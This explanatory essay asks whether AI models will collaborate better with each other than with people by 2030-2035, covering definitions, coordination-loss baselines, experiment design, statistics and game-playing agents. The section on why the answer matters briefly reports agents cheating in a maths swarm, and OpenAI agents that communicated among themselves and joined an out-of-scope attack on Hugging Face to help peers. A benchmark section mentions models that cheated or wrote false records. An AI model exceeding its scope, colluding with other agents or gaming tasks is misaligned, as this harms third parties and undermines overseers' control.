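# Will AI models collaborate better with each other than with people by 2030 to 2035?

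## What the question asks

Large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, do a growing share of their work with people, such as programmers, or with other models. Coordination problems can reduce the performance of either kind of team, and researchers have begun to measure by how much. The question is whether, in the early 2030s, models will work together markedly better than they work with people.

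In a small programming job, the owners of an image library might want two changes. One lets users edit an image after loading it, the other keeps a backup copy, and both affect the code that saves an image to disk. Two models could make one change each, working on separate copies of the code, exchanging messages and merging their work at the end. One of the models could then do a similar job with a human programmer instead of the other model. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks for pairs of models, built from twelve open-source software libraries, and one of the tasks closely resembles this job.

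If more tests pass after the first week than after the second, the first week's merged code is better, but the model may not have worked better with the other model than with the programmer. The other model may simply write better code than the programmer does, in which case the result is weak evidence about how well either pair worked together.

A *model* is a trained neural network, today usually a large language model, and an *agent* is a model that can take actions with tools, such as editing files or running tests. A *model-only team* is two or more models working on a shared task with no person among them. A *mixed team* has at least one person and at least one model. A person counts as a member only if they take part in the work, for example by answering a model's question halfway through or rewriting a function it wrote. Someone who only writes the request and comes back for the result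 is not a member.

Khatua and colleagues define collaboration as two or more agents or people working together towards a shared goal, and reserve "coordination" for the ability to act and communicate in accordance with others. Collaboration can be measured by how the members divide the work, share information, adapt to a partner and repair errors. A majority vote among models that never see each other's work involves none of these activities, so it falls outside the question.

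Experimenters can study these activities more or less separately. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) gave two agents the same maze with about half the cells hidden from each, so that they had to share information, and required both to agree on every move. In one exchange, two copies of grok-3, a model from xAI, failed to adapt to each other. The first wrote positions as row then column without explaining this, and the second used column then row. The mismatch was not obvious at first because the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) look the same either way. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested repair by having models take over a session in which a weaker model had cheated or written a false record. The leading models passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same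 tasks themselves.

### Three meanings of "better"

On the *output reading*, models collaborate better with each other if model-only teams produce better results than mixed teams on the same task. Everything that affects the result counts, including differences in skill between partners. This is what an employer choosing between two teams wants to know.

The *partner reading* concerns the pairing itself. Here the claim is that a model loses less to coordination with a model partner than with a human one, after allowing for each partner's own ability. Two quantities go into it. A member's *solo score* is what that member achieves working alone with all the information the task needs. The *coordination loss* is a solo baseline minus the team's score. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, take the best member as the baseline:

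loss = max(solo score of member 1, solo score of member 2) − team score

One can also use the average member, so anyone who reports a loss has to name the baseline.

The *human-team comparison* is between model-only teams and human-only teams. It includes no mixed teams, so it doesn't show how models work with people, though readers often think it does.

Some invented figures show how the answers can differ. The scores are percentages of tests passed.

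| Team | Solo scores | Team score | Loss against best member | Loss against average member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A and model B | 60 and 90 | 70 | 20 | 5 |
| Model A and a programmer | 60 and 60 | 57 | 3 | 3 |
| Two programmers | 60 and 60 | 72 | −12 | −12 |

The output reading is true, at 70 against 57, but the partner reading is false, because model A loses more with model B than with the programmer on either baseline. The models also do worse than the human team, since the two programmers gain from each other and beat the model pair.

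A small change in the scores can alter even this result. If the model pair had scored 73, its loss against the average member would have been 2 points, less than the 3 points lost with the programmer, but its loss against the best member would still have been 17. The output and partner readings can also disagree in the opposite direction. If model A reaches 75 with an expert who scores 95 alone, and 58 with a copy of itself, the mixed team has the much better result, but the copies lose less on both baselines.

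A partner's ability can strongly affect the score. Sun and colleagues split puzzles between two models and graded the answers from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, averaged 0.35 with a copy of itself and between 0.71 and 0.76 with the much stronger GPT-5, depending on which model took which role. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.93. Differences in ability, rather than compatibility, probably explain most of the gap between these scores.

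The partner reading requires comparing model partners with human ones, but the coding experiment of Khatua and colleagues tested only model partners. Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features, which shows a coordination loss with a model partner. Khatua and colleagues contrast this with human teams, which usually gain from an extra member, but they offer that as a general observation and give no human score on the same tasks.

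Wu and colleagues come closer to comparing models with human teams. Some of their tasks reuse recorded negotiations between people, such as two campers dividing food, water and firewood that each values differently. The leading models reached the best joint deal in 24% of runs, compared with only 1 of the 13 human pairs. But the people were bargaining for their own points, while the models aimed for the highest joint total, so even this comparison is loose. It also doesn't show how well a model would negotiate with a person.

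Much of the forecast depends on whether losses with model partners and losses with human partners will shrink together, which is an open question. Khatua and colleagues theorise that both kinds of cooperation rely on the same coordination abilities. If they are right, training that makes models better partners for each other should also make them better partners for people, and the output reading could come true because models become more able, while the partner reading stays false. Davidson and colleagues are more doubtful about transfer. They note that research on collaboration has mostly aimed at making models helpful to people, and that it is unclear how much of that progress carries over to pairs of models.

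### Which models count as "each other"

The second model in the coding job could be a copy of the first, a different model from the same developer, or a model from a rival developer. A result for one of these pairings may not hold for the others.

Copies of a model share their training, and so their habits of expression. In the maze experiments, which used models from 2025, Davidson and colleagues found that the odds of any disagreement were 40% lower between copies than between different models. The two copies of grok-3 still got into a muddle over rows and columns, though. When copies did disagree, they were about as likely to be disputing strategy or the meaning of terms as comparable pairs of different models. Fewer disagreements may not be a good sign, since two copies can make the same mistake and neither will object.

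Some evidence suggests that models collaborate better with others from the same developer's family. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a small Google model, did no better in the mazes with OpenAI's stronger GPT-4.1 than with its own copy, but did well with Google's larger gemini-2.5-flash. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) also found better coordination when the models came from one family, such as successive versions of Meta's Llama, although people outperformed them in one of the games. However, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4 scored slightly higher in the mazes with Google and OpenAI partners than any of those models did with a copy, but the difference was within the margin of error. Sun and colleagues saw no gap between same-family and cross-family pairs, but they had only one same-family pair.

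Models from rival developers differ in more than phrasing. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 16 models from seven providers against each other in 38 games and found that willingness to cooperate varied by provider. A model may therefore have a partner that is more or less willing to cooperate than it is, in addition to any trouble understanding that partner. *GPTNT* (2026) used a bomb-defusal game that players must communicate to solve. On average, models devoted more of the game to messages when their partner was a different kind of model. The extra communication could be an inefficiency caused by unfamiliarity or a sensible response to it.

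A programmer is always a stranger to the model in this sense, so the closest equivalent of a human partner is a rival company's model. But a company can run as many copies of one model as it can pay for, and teams of copies may well be the most common model-only teams. Both kinds of partner therefore matter to the forecast. An unqualified claim about "models" should also hold for strangers, so results from copies alone can't support it.

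### What the dates and the scope require

"By 2030 to 2035" could mean that the claim first becomes true at some point in those years, that it holds from the start of 2030 to the end of 2035, or that it is true at the end of 2035, whatever happened earlier.

The answer could change between 2030 and 2035, because the question compares two kinds of team. Model-only teams could overtake teams of models and people in 2031, then fall behind in 2034 because people had acquired better tools or developers had trained models to work with people. Many other AI forecasts concern events that can't be undone, such as a system writing a publishable number theory paper.

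Some of the probabilities have a fixed order. A claim that is true throughout the period is also true at its end, and a claim that is true at the end has been true at some time by then. So

P(true throughout) ≤ P(true at the end of 2035) ≤ P(true at some time by the end of 2035)

The reading "first true within 2030 to 2035" does not fit into this order. If the claim came true in 2028 and stayed true, it would be false under this reading, and a forecaster who had expected exactly that would lose the bet on a technicality.

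Published forecasts vary in the same way. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, mostly write "by the end of" a year, but for economic growth they ask about a four-year period that ends before a deadline. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, also used "by the end of" when he gave better than even odds that there would be clear examples of AIs cooperating without multi-agent training by the end of 2025. For a comparison of teams, the most practical target is the state of affairs at the end of 2035, because experimenters can test it with the models and people available then, and the answer still makes sense if the claim comes true early. The question also needs to specify the size of the lead, since "markedly better" should exclude a difference that could disappear when someone repeats the experiment.

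The answer also depends on how widely the claim must hold. Something close to it has already been shown in one narrow domain. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) cites work from 2019 on the cooking game Overcooked, where agents that had practised only with copies of themselves made poor partners for people. If one such game were enough, there would be no need for a forecast. Requiring the claim to hold in every domain is just as unhelpful. Ren and Khoja apply that kind of rule to their question on whether AI will outperform most human mathematicians, which resolves as "no" if a single niche area of mathematics remains beyond the publicly available systems. Under the same rule, the answer here would be "no" if mixed teams stayed ahead in just one type of work.

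Forecasters can reasonably count a narrow result as true for its own domain, note its date, and keep it as evidence. The general claim requires models to collaborate better with each other than with people across a broad range of the work that people and models ordinarily share, and forecasters should choose that range before they see the results. Ren and Khoja do something similar for computer-aided design by asking whether an AI could do more than 99% of the labour that people did in 2025.

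### Why the answer matters

The answer affects which roles people have in an organisation. If only the output reading comes true, model-only teams outperform mixed teams because the models are capable, and more skilled staff could make them competitive again. If the partner reading comes true as well, a team would still do worse with a person than with an equally capable model. Employers would then have a reason to limit people to setting goals and checking the results.

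Work becomes harder for people to inspect as more of it passes between models. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a swarm of mathematics agents that coordinated through a bulletin board, private messages and a shared library of successful submissions. Nobody actively monitored the channel they had for reporting bugs or grievances. Some agents cheated, and whistleblowers among the agents later challenged the cheating, both without outside intervention.

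Willingness to help a partner is normally part of good teamwork, but it can serve a goal that no person approved. Wu and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents found a way to communicate with one another during a cybersecurity test. The agents joined an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had recognised that this was out of scope. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed their participation partly to a general inclination to help their "peers".

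## How to test it fairly

A *partner-swap test* keeps one model and its task fixed and changes only whether the partner is another model or a person. In the image-library job, the same model would write the editing feature every time, and experimenters would randomly assign the backup feature to a second model or a programmer. If nothing else differs, any difference in the results comes from the partner. But experimenters can easily change something else by accident, such as the time allowed or the way the partners exchange messages. To interpret the result, they also need to know how well each partner works alone.

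### The procedure

Experimenters first choose tasks that need more than one team member. They can give each member facts the other lacks, or set a job too large for one member to finish by the deadline. To check a task, they give one member only its share of the information and the usual deadline. If that member scores about as well as a whole team, the task doesn't require collaboration.

Each member then works alone to get a solo score, with all the information and as much working time and computing power as the whole team will have. Otherwise, a pair could beat its members simply because two workers have more time than one. Some tests, such as the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark of Wu and colleagues, score a model's teamwork only on tasks it can solve alone. This rules out lack of ability as the cause of a failure, but it also means the team cannot show a gain over its members.

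Solo scores are harder to measure for people than for models, because people remember the task, while a model can repeat it with its memory cleared. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), participants did a task alone, worked in groups of three, and then did the same task alone again. This order shows how much each person learned from the group, but it would distort a measurement of coordination loss, because the group's members would already have thought about the answer. People's solo scores should therefore come from different tasks of the same kind and difficulty.

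Some tasks are beyond any single team member, even one with all the information. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that comparisons with a solo performer exclude such tasks. The output reading can still include them because it needs only team scores, but calculating a loss requires a solo score, which these tasks don't have.

For the partner swap, the experimenters assign partners at random and give them all the same instructions and means of communication. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) used much of this design in a word-guessing game with ten rounds. In the hybrid games, either a person or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, chosen at random, played each round, and the model received the same prompt and feedback as the people. Other games had only people or only the model, and some people played all ten rounds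 alone. But each person in the hybrid games played only one round, so partners couldn't adapt to each other, which is a large part of collaboration.

The experimenters in that study did not tell participants that some guesses might come from a model. Concealment stops people's attitudes to AI from affecting the result, but people at work usually know when their partner is a model, so an experiment on the output reading should tell participants. Sessions for the partner reading are worth running both with and without disclosure, because a lead that shrinks under concealment comes partly from attitudes. The fixed model should also be tested both with and without being told what its partner is, because its behaviour may change if its prompt calls one partner "the user" and the other "another agent".

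People also need practice with the model before the sessions count. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (2026) used a game in which a person and an artificial agent herd moving targets into a zone. Each person played 24 rounds with the agent, and the experimenters discarded the first six as practice. The other 18 rounds used the same order and starting positions as an earlier experiment with pairs of people, so the scores of human pairs and mixed pairs were comparable.

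The next step is to match the budgets. Two models can exchange dozens of messages while a person reads one, so teams given equal time may exchange very different numbers of messages. For the partner reading, the fixed model should have the same number of turns and the same computing power with either partner. For the output reading, the teams should have the same deadline and a comparable total cost, including wages. Because a day's wages can buy a lot of computing, matching costs may favour model-only teams, so experimenters should report results at more than one budget.

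The people or programs that score the work should have no information about which team produced it. Hidden tests can score code this way. For design work, the judges can be people outside the teams. In *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), mixed teams made 7,266 advertisements, and 1,168 outside raters judged their quality. The experimenters then ran 1,152 of the ads on the platform X to see how they performed with the public. In *Towards AI as Colleagues* (Quan, Albassam and colleagues, 2026), 20 participants instead rated the outcomes of their own brainstorming sessions. Such ratings show how the collaboration felt, but people who enjoyed a session may overrate its results.

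Finally, the experimenters report every pairing they ran. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on customer-service tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. A researcher who tried several model partners and reported only the best could gain that much even if model partners had no general advantage. A full set of pairings for one model includes a copy of it, a model from a rival developer, a novice and an expert, with pairs of people added for the human-team comparison. *Pairit* (2026) describes a platform for such experiments that can put any number of people and models into one live session.

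### The choice of baseline

Coordination loss is a solo baseline minus the team's score. For a pair, the baseline can be either the higher solo score (the best member) or the mean of the two (the average member). Suppose a model scores 0.90 alone and a person scores 0.70 alone. The model and a copy of it score 0.80 together, and the model and the person score 0.72. The mixed pair then has a larger coordination loss than the model pair if the baseline is the best member (0.18 versus 0.10), but a smaller one if the baseline is the average member (0.08 versus 0.10).

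| Team | Team score | Best member alone | Loss against best | Average member alone | Loss against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Model and person | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

The model pair's raw score is 0.08 higher than the mixed pair's, so the output reading is true in this example. The model pair also loses less than the mixed pair when each is compared with its best member (0.10 versus 0.18), but it loses more when each is compared with its average member (0.10 versus 0.08). A researcher could therefore publish either answer to the partner reading from the same four measurements.

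The same model is the best member of both teams, so the best-member baseline is 0.90 for both, and the difference between their losses, 0.08, is just the raw lead. This will happen whenever the fixed model is at least as able as both of its partners. In those cases the baseline doesn't adjust for the person's lower ability, so it can't show whether the partner reading is correct.

It does answer the practical question of whether to form a team at all, which goes with the output reading. Here the model alone beats both teams, so an employer with a task that one member can do should give it to the model alone. Research on human teams makes the same distinction. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) uses "strong synergy" for a team that at least matches its best member and "weak synergy" for one that at least matches its members' average. On three group exercises from psychology, including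 one about surviving on the Moon, its teams of models achieved weak synergy but not strong synergy. Whether they count as a success therefore depends on which baseline is reported.

The average-member baseline suits the partner reading better, since a weaker partner lowers the standard the team has to meet. But it makes an assumption about how much a partner's ability should matter. Let *w* be the amount that one extra point of partner ability would add to the team's score if coordination stayed the same. The model partner is 0.20 better alone than the person, so

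extra loss with the person = (0.80 − 0.72) − *w* × (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.08 − 0.20*w*

In this example, the best-member baseline sets *w* to 0 and gives 0.08, while the average-member baseline sets *w* to ½ and gives −0.02. The result is positive only when *w* is below 0.4, so the model coordinates better with its copy only if each extra point of partner ability adds less than 0.4 points to the team's score.

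The true value of *w* depends on the task. If one member can find the answer and the other only has to accept it, a weak partner does little harm and *w* is small. Psychologists call a task conjunctive when every member has to complete their part. The weakest member then limits the team's performance, so *w* may be close to 1. The image-library job is partly conjunctive, because the merged code fails if either feature is broken. *Synergetic effects in working teams* defines a gain from teamwork as performance above the team's potential, and for a conjunctive task the mixed pair's potential may be nearer 0.70 than 0.80. If it is 0.70, the pair's result of 0.72 shows no loss from teamwork.

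Experimenters can avoid most of this difficulty by matching partners by their solo scores. If the person scores 0.70 alone, the experimenters also pair the fixed model with a weaker model that scores 0.70 alone. The two teams then have the same baselines, the term with *w* disappears, and the difference in team scores equals the difference in losses. However, the weaker model may also communicate worse than the models people would actually use. Experimenters can also run the fixed model with many partners of different ability and estimate *w* from the results. Ideally a study would do both. If it does neither, the average-member baseline is a reasonable default.

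### How many sessions a test needs

The scores in the example could be success rates, so that model-only pairs succeed in 80% of sessions and mixed pairs in 72%. Chance can easily produce a gap of 8 points in a small experiment. By convention, experimenters accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, counting errors in both directions, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size, which statisticians call 80% power. A formula from the consultancy Select Statistics gives the number of independent sessions, *n*, for each arm of the experiment:

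*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.80 and *p*₂ = 0.72,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.1600 + 0.2016) / 0.0064 ≈ 443

The experiment therefore needs about 440 sessions with model partners and another 440 with people. As a check, the same formula gives 290 sessions per arm for telling 80% from 70%, close to the 295 in a table from the MRC CBU, a Cambridge research unit (*Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*). A human arm of this size is feasible, since Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people and collected 495 conversations, three for each of 165 customer-service tasks, in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*.

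Model-only sessions are much cheaper than sessions with people, but running more of them improves precision only to a limited extent. With 443 sessions in each arm, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 percentage points. Unlimited model-only sessions would reduce it only to 2.1, because the uncertainty in the human arm would remain.

The number 443 also depends on every session being independent, which is rarely true. If a programmer who collaborates poorly takes part in five sessions, all five results are lower. People with equal solo scores can differ in how well they collaborate. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Weidmann found that people's ability to work with AI was statistically distinct from their ability to work alone, and was related to theory of mind, the capacity to infer what others know and think.

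*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction for repeated observations of this kind. The experimenters multiply the number of sessions by

1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

where *m* is the number of sessions per person and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same person. In practice most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, although the range is wide. If each person takes part in five sessions and *ρ* is 0.20, the multiplier is 1.8, and the human arm needs about 800 sessions from 160 people instead of 443 sessions from 443 people.

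Repeated models are a greater problem, because a handful of partner models may supply the entire model-only arm. If there are *k* partner models, and sessions that share one have a correlation of *ρ*, the arm is worth at most *k*/*ρ* independent sessions, however long the experiment runs. Five partner models with a correlation of 0.05 are worth at most 100. To reach 443, the experimenters would need more than 22 partner models. This limit applies because the forecast concerns models in general. It wouldn't apply to a claim about those five models alone.

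Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found the same limit in a design where models judge other models' texts. With five models, raising the number of trials per combination from 200 to 3,000 increased the chance of detecting a 5-point effect from 66% to 85%. With eight models and 200 trials each, the chance was 86%. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* warns that analyses that treat only the participants as a sample can be seriously biased when the things participants respond to are also a sample. In a partner-swap test, the people, the partner models and the tasks are all samples from larger groups.

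It helps to use the same tasks with AI partners and human partners. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, which removes some of the variation due to hard and easy questions. The same method works for comparing two kinds of partner. Ignoring that some questions are related can make results look more precise than they are. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was about three times as large after he accounted for the grouping.

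A statistically significant difference may still be too small to matter. If model-only pairs led by 0.8 points instead of 8, about 44,000 sessions per arm would be enough to detect it, but few employers would reorganise their teams for so small a lead. With 443 sessions per arm, an observed lead of 8 points would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 14 points, so the test might show that a lead exists without showing whether it is trivial or very large.

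The remedy is to choose a margin beforehand and require the whole confidence interval for the lead to lie above it. This takes many sessions when the margin is close to the true lead. If the true rates are 80% and 72% and the margin is 5 points, distinguishing a lead of 8 points from a lead of 5 takes about 3,150 sessions per arm.

Differences in coordination loss can be even harder to detect, because the solo scores add errors. In the worked example, the mixed pair's advantage was only 0.02 when measured against the average member. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 8,600 sessions for each of the four scores. The reversal shows that the baseline matters, but an experiment of ordinary size couldn't distinguish a reversal that small from chance.

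### Errors and how to recognise them

Many studies use models instead of people to play the user, because models are cheap and always available. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of this substitution by giving the same customer-service agent the same tasks with either a real person or one of 31 models playing the customer. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulated customer. The simulated customers tended to give all the relevant details at once and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. As the customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for people.

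An experiment that uses a simulated person in the mixed team will therefore probably overestimate that team's performance and hide a real lead for model-only teams. But the bias can run the other way. The agent had a lower success rate with four models specially trained to imitate people than with real people, perhaps because the models followed the role poorly. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an average could look right but be wrong for many of the people it represents. To check for these errors, experimenters can repeat a sample of easy and hard tasks from each domain with real people, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, and see whether the conclusions change.

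If a model counts as a partner in its own right, giving complete information at the start is simply good teamwork. On that view, the study by Zhou and colleagues is a partner-swap test whose results favour model partners, although it measured no solo scores and every model was playing a customer instead of working in its usual way. The study bears more on the output reading than on the partner reading.

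Testing novices in place of experts can be just as misleading. Novices lower the human solo score and usually the mixed team's score, which makes the model-only team look better when teams are judged by their output. The warning signs are solo scores well below those of professionals and mixed-team scores that are still rising when the experiment ends. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks researchers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. These details let readers judge which people a result applies to.

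People need experience with the model as well as the task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments in which people received advice from AI. There was tentative evidence that human–AI teams did somewhat better in experiments that told people how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with better teamwork only when people also had that feedback. A skilled programmer who has never seen the model's typical mistakes is still a novice at working with it, so practice sessions should show people how their decisions turned out.

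An interface can suit one side better than the other. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (Virdi and Pu, 2026), people had to describe a picture in typed instructions during 15-minute sessions, and they fell behind mainly on exact proportions. Models are at a disadvantage with software that relies on screen images and mouse clicks. In *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration*, only the human partner could submit an advertisement, so a model-only team could not have used the same workspace unchanged. When the interface causes a performance gap, the gap is concentrated in the few actions that the interface makes awkward. If the gap closes when people can point or draw, or when models can read the underlying file, the interface was the cause.

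Experimenters can detect unequal budgets by recording the time, messages and computing each team uses and plotting its score against them. If the model-only team and the human-AI team lie on the same rising curve, and the model-only team is further along it, extra resources explain its lead. A lead that remains when both teams have used equal amounts is stronger evidence that models collaborate better with each other than with people. The solo runs need the same check, because if a team uses twice the computing of its solo baseline, the extra computing can hide a coordination loss.

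Models that judge written work tend to prefer text written by models. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) found this when it asked models to choose between human and model descriptions of the same items. In Żatuchin's re-analysis of the later published data, five judge models each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. If similar models scored a partner-swap test, they could give model-only teams a large lead that human judges would not.

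A judge from a rival developer would not remove this bias, because the judges Żatuchin tested largely shared the preference for model writing. Żatuchin estimated their extra preference for their own text at only 1.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The order of the texts decided about 40% of the choices in a typical run, so each comparison has to appear in both orders. Żatuchin cites work by Chen and colleagues in which rewriting both answers in one style reduced models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. Such rewriting may also reduce the general preference for model writing, but the experimenters would have to make sure that it didn't fix flaws in the human text.

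Even unbiased judges can make a result look more precise than it is. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences between judge models accounted for more than 94% of the variance in scores on a conversation benchmark at its default settings. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors were 53% to 70% too small when they ignored the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. Running more sessions doesn't fix this, because it only narrows the interval around one judge's scores. The best check is to have people and several models score the same blinded sample. If the model-only team leads by 10 points when models judge and by 2 when people judge, most of the 10-point lead comes from the judging.

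Automatic checks can also be wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service experiment, a program marked each conversation as a success or failure by comparing the final database with the expected one. People judged about 71% of the marked failures to be successes, and about a third of the marked successes to be failures or only partial successes. Verdicts can differ, for instance, when an agent reaches a valid solution other than the expected one. Experimenters who use a program to score teams should first confirm on a sample that its verdicts match those of people who know the work.

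Tasks that one member could do alone perhaps produce the most misleading results, because the experiment can appear sound. The model-only team can win with blind scoring and matched budgets, even though one member did everything and the result measures solo ability. Experimenters can check for this simply by blocking messages between partners in some sessions. If the score hardly changes, there was little collaboration to measure. Such tasks may make both coordination losses look small, and so count against the partner reading without good reason.

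### Sample resolution statements

A forecast needs a written rule that two people who disagree would both accept in advance. The rules below apply to the situation at the end of 2035 and allow an extra year for publication. Both set a margin of 5 percentage points (one task in twenty), which is a judgement about what counts as "markedly better". If the true success rates were 80% and 70%, a study would need about 1,160 sessions per arm to have an 80% chance of showing a lead above that margin, before adjusting for people and models that take part in more than one session. If nobody runs suitable studies, forecasters should treat the question as void, because a lack of research isn't evidence that the claim is false.

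For the output reading:

In the second half of 2035, at least two research groups with no shared staff or data run randomised comparisons of model-only pairs and mixed pairs of one person and one model. The tasks cover software development, data analysis, report writing, visual design, planning and customer service, and each group publishes its task list before the first session. All models are publicly available. The people have at least two years' paid experience of the work and 20 hours' practice with the model. Both kinds of pair have the same deadline, and the model-only pairs cost no more than the mixed pairs. Blinded human experts, or automatic checks they have approved, score the results. The claim is true if two conditions hold in each study. The whole 95% confidence interval for the model-only pairs' lead in success rate must be above 5 percentage points, both when the two models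 are copies and when they come from rival developers. Model-only pairs must also lead in at least five of the six kinds of work. Only results published by the end of 2036 count.

A test that compares AI partners with human partners should also match them on ability. In 2035 the strongest models may be far better than experts at many tasks, so experimenters may have to use smaller or older models to match the human partners. They should also report results with the strongest models, so readers can see whether the matching changed the answer.

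> In the second half of 2035, at least two research groups that share no staff or data run partner-swap tests on the same six kinds of work, with experienced people, published task lists and blinded scoring as in the output statement. Each test uses fixed models from at least three developers. The researchers randomly pair each fixed model with either a person or a model from a rival developer, and the two partners' solo scores on that kind of work differ by no more than 3 percentage points. The fixed model gets the same number of turns and the same computing budget with either partner. The claim is true if, in both studies, the coordination loss with the person is greater than the loss with the model partner by a margin whose whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 percentage points, both when loss is measured against the best member and when it is measured against the average member.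 Only results published by the end of 2036 count.

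## Game-playing agents with copies, strangers and people

Since 2019, researchers have run experiments that resemble partner-swap tests, using agents that play cooperative games. Most of these agents are small neural networks that can play only one game. They learn by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and shifting towards those that earn more reward. In *self-play* an agent plays with a copy of itself, and in *cross-play* it plays with a separately trained agent. Some experiments add human partners. The agents usually do best with their copies, but working out whether they do worse with people than with unfamiliar agents takes some care.

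### How self-play produces conventions

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two agents that meet in a corridor and have to pass each other. Each can keep to its left or its right, and they get past and earn 1 point only if they make the same choice.

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps left | 1 | 0 |
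| Agent keeps right | 0 | 1 |

During self-play training, both players share this reward. If one keeps left with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, their expected score is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

A small increase in *p* changes the score by 2*q* − 1 times that increase. Untrained agents start with random settings, so *q* might be 0.52 instead of 0.5. Keeping left then scores slightly higher than keeping right, so *p* goes up. That raises the other player's score for keeping left too, so *q* goes up, and this continues until both players always keep left and score 1 every time. If both had started at 0.48, they would have ended up on the right with the same score.

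Keeping left has become a *convention*, an arbitrary shared habit that helps partners only if both follow it. By the end of training, the agent no longer meets partners who keep right, so it has no reason to learn how to work with one.

If half of all training runs end on each side, agents average 1 point with their copies and half a point with separately trained agents or with people, whichever side people prefer. People are no worse as partners here than separately trained agents, so comparing people only with copies would give a misleading answer to the partner reading of the question.

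This problem matters less in competitive games such as Go, where self-play has produced agents that beat the best human players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why with two simple games. An agent that expects perfect play gets 7 points instead of 3 when its opponent makes a mistake in the competitive game, but 1 point instead of 8 when its partner makes a mistake in the cooperative game.

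### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, and the team earns 20 points per soup. They played in five kitchens. In Cramped Room the cooks easily collide, and in Coordination Ring they have to move around a loop without blocking each other. In Asymmetric Advantages each cook is better placed for different jobs. In Forced Coordination neither cook can make and serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

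Some agents trained only with copies of themselves or with a small population of other agents. Another trained with a network that imitated people. The researchers built that network from recordings of pairs of people playing, and used separate recordings to build a human stand-in for testing.

The self-play agents did very well with copies and far worse with the stand-in, partly because the stand-in was a weaker player. To find out how much of the drop this explained, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with the test stand-in itself, so that it knew exactly what kind of partner to expect. This agent generally scored less with the stand-in than two self-play copies scored together, which reflects the stand-in's limited ability. But it scored much more than the self-play agents did with the same stand-in. This second gap is a coordination loss, meaning that the self-play agents had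 trouble working with a humanlike partner beyond the effect of its lower ability.

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained on human play did better than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better one in the remaining two. Its advantage was smaller than with the stand-in, perhaps because real people learned to work around the agents' habits. In Coordination Ring, for example, the self-play agents tended to keep to one direction and collide with people until the people gave way. The researchers left out 41 recordings in which people mostly watched or obstructed the agent. With those included, the human-trained agent's lead over the self-play agent was no longer quite significant (*p* = 0.06).

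Model-only teams did not always do better. From one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, an agent paired with the stand-in beat the self-play pair, probably because self-play had not taught the agents the stand-in's role well. The comparison with real people is also inexact, because the researchers improved the agents' training after the human games and updated only the simulated results. The published scores with copies and with people therefore come from slightly different agents.

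### Hanabi and Other-Play

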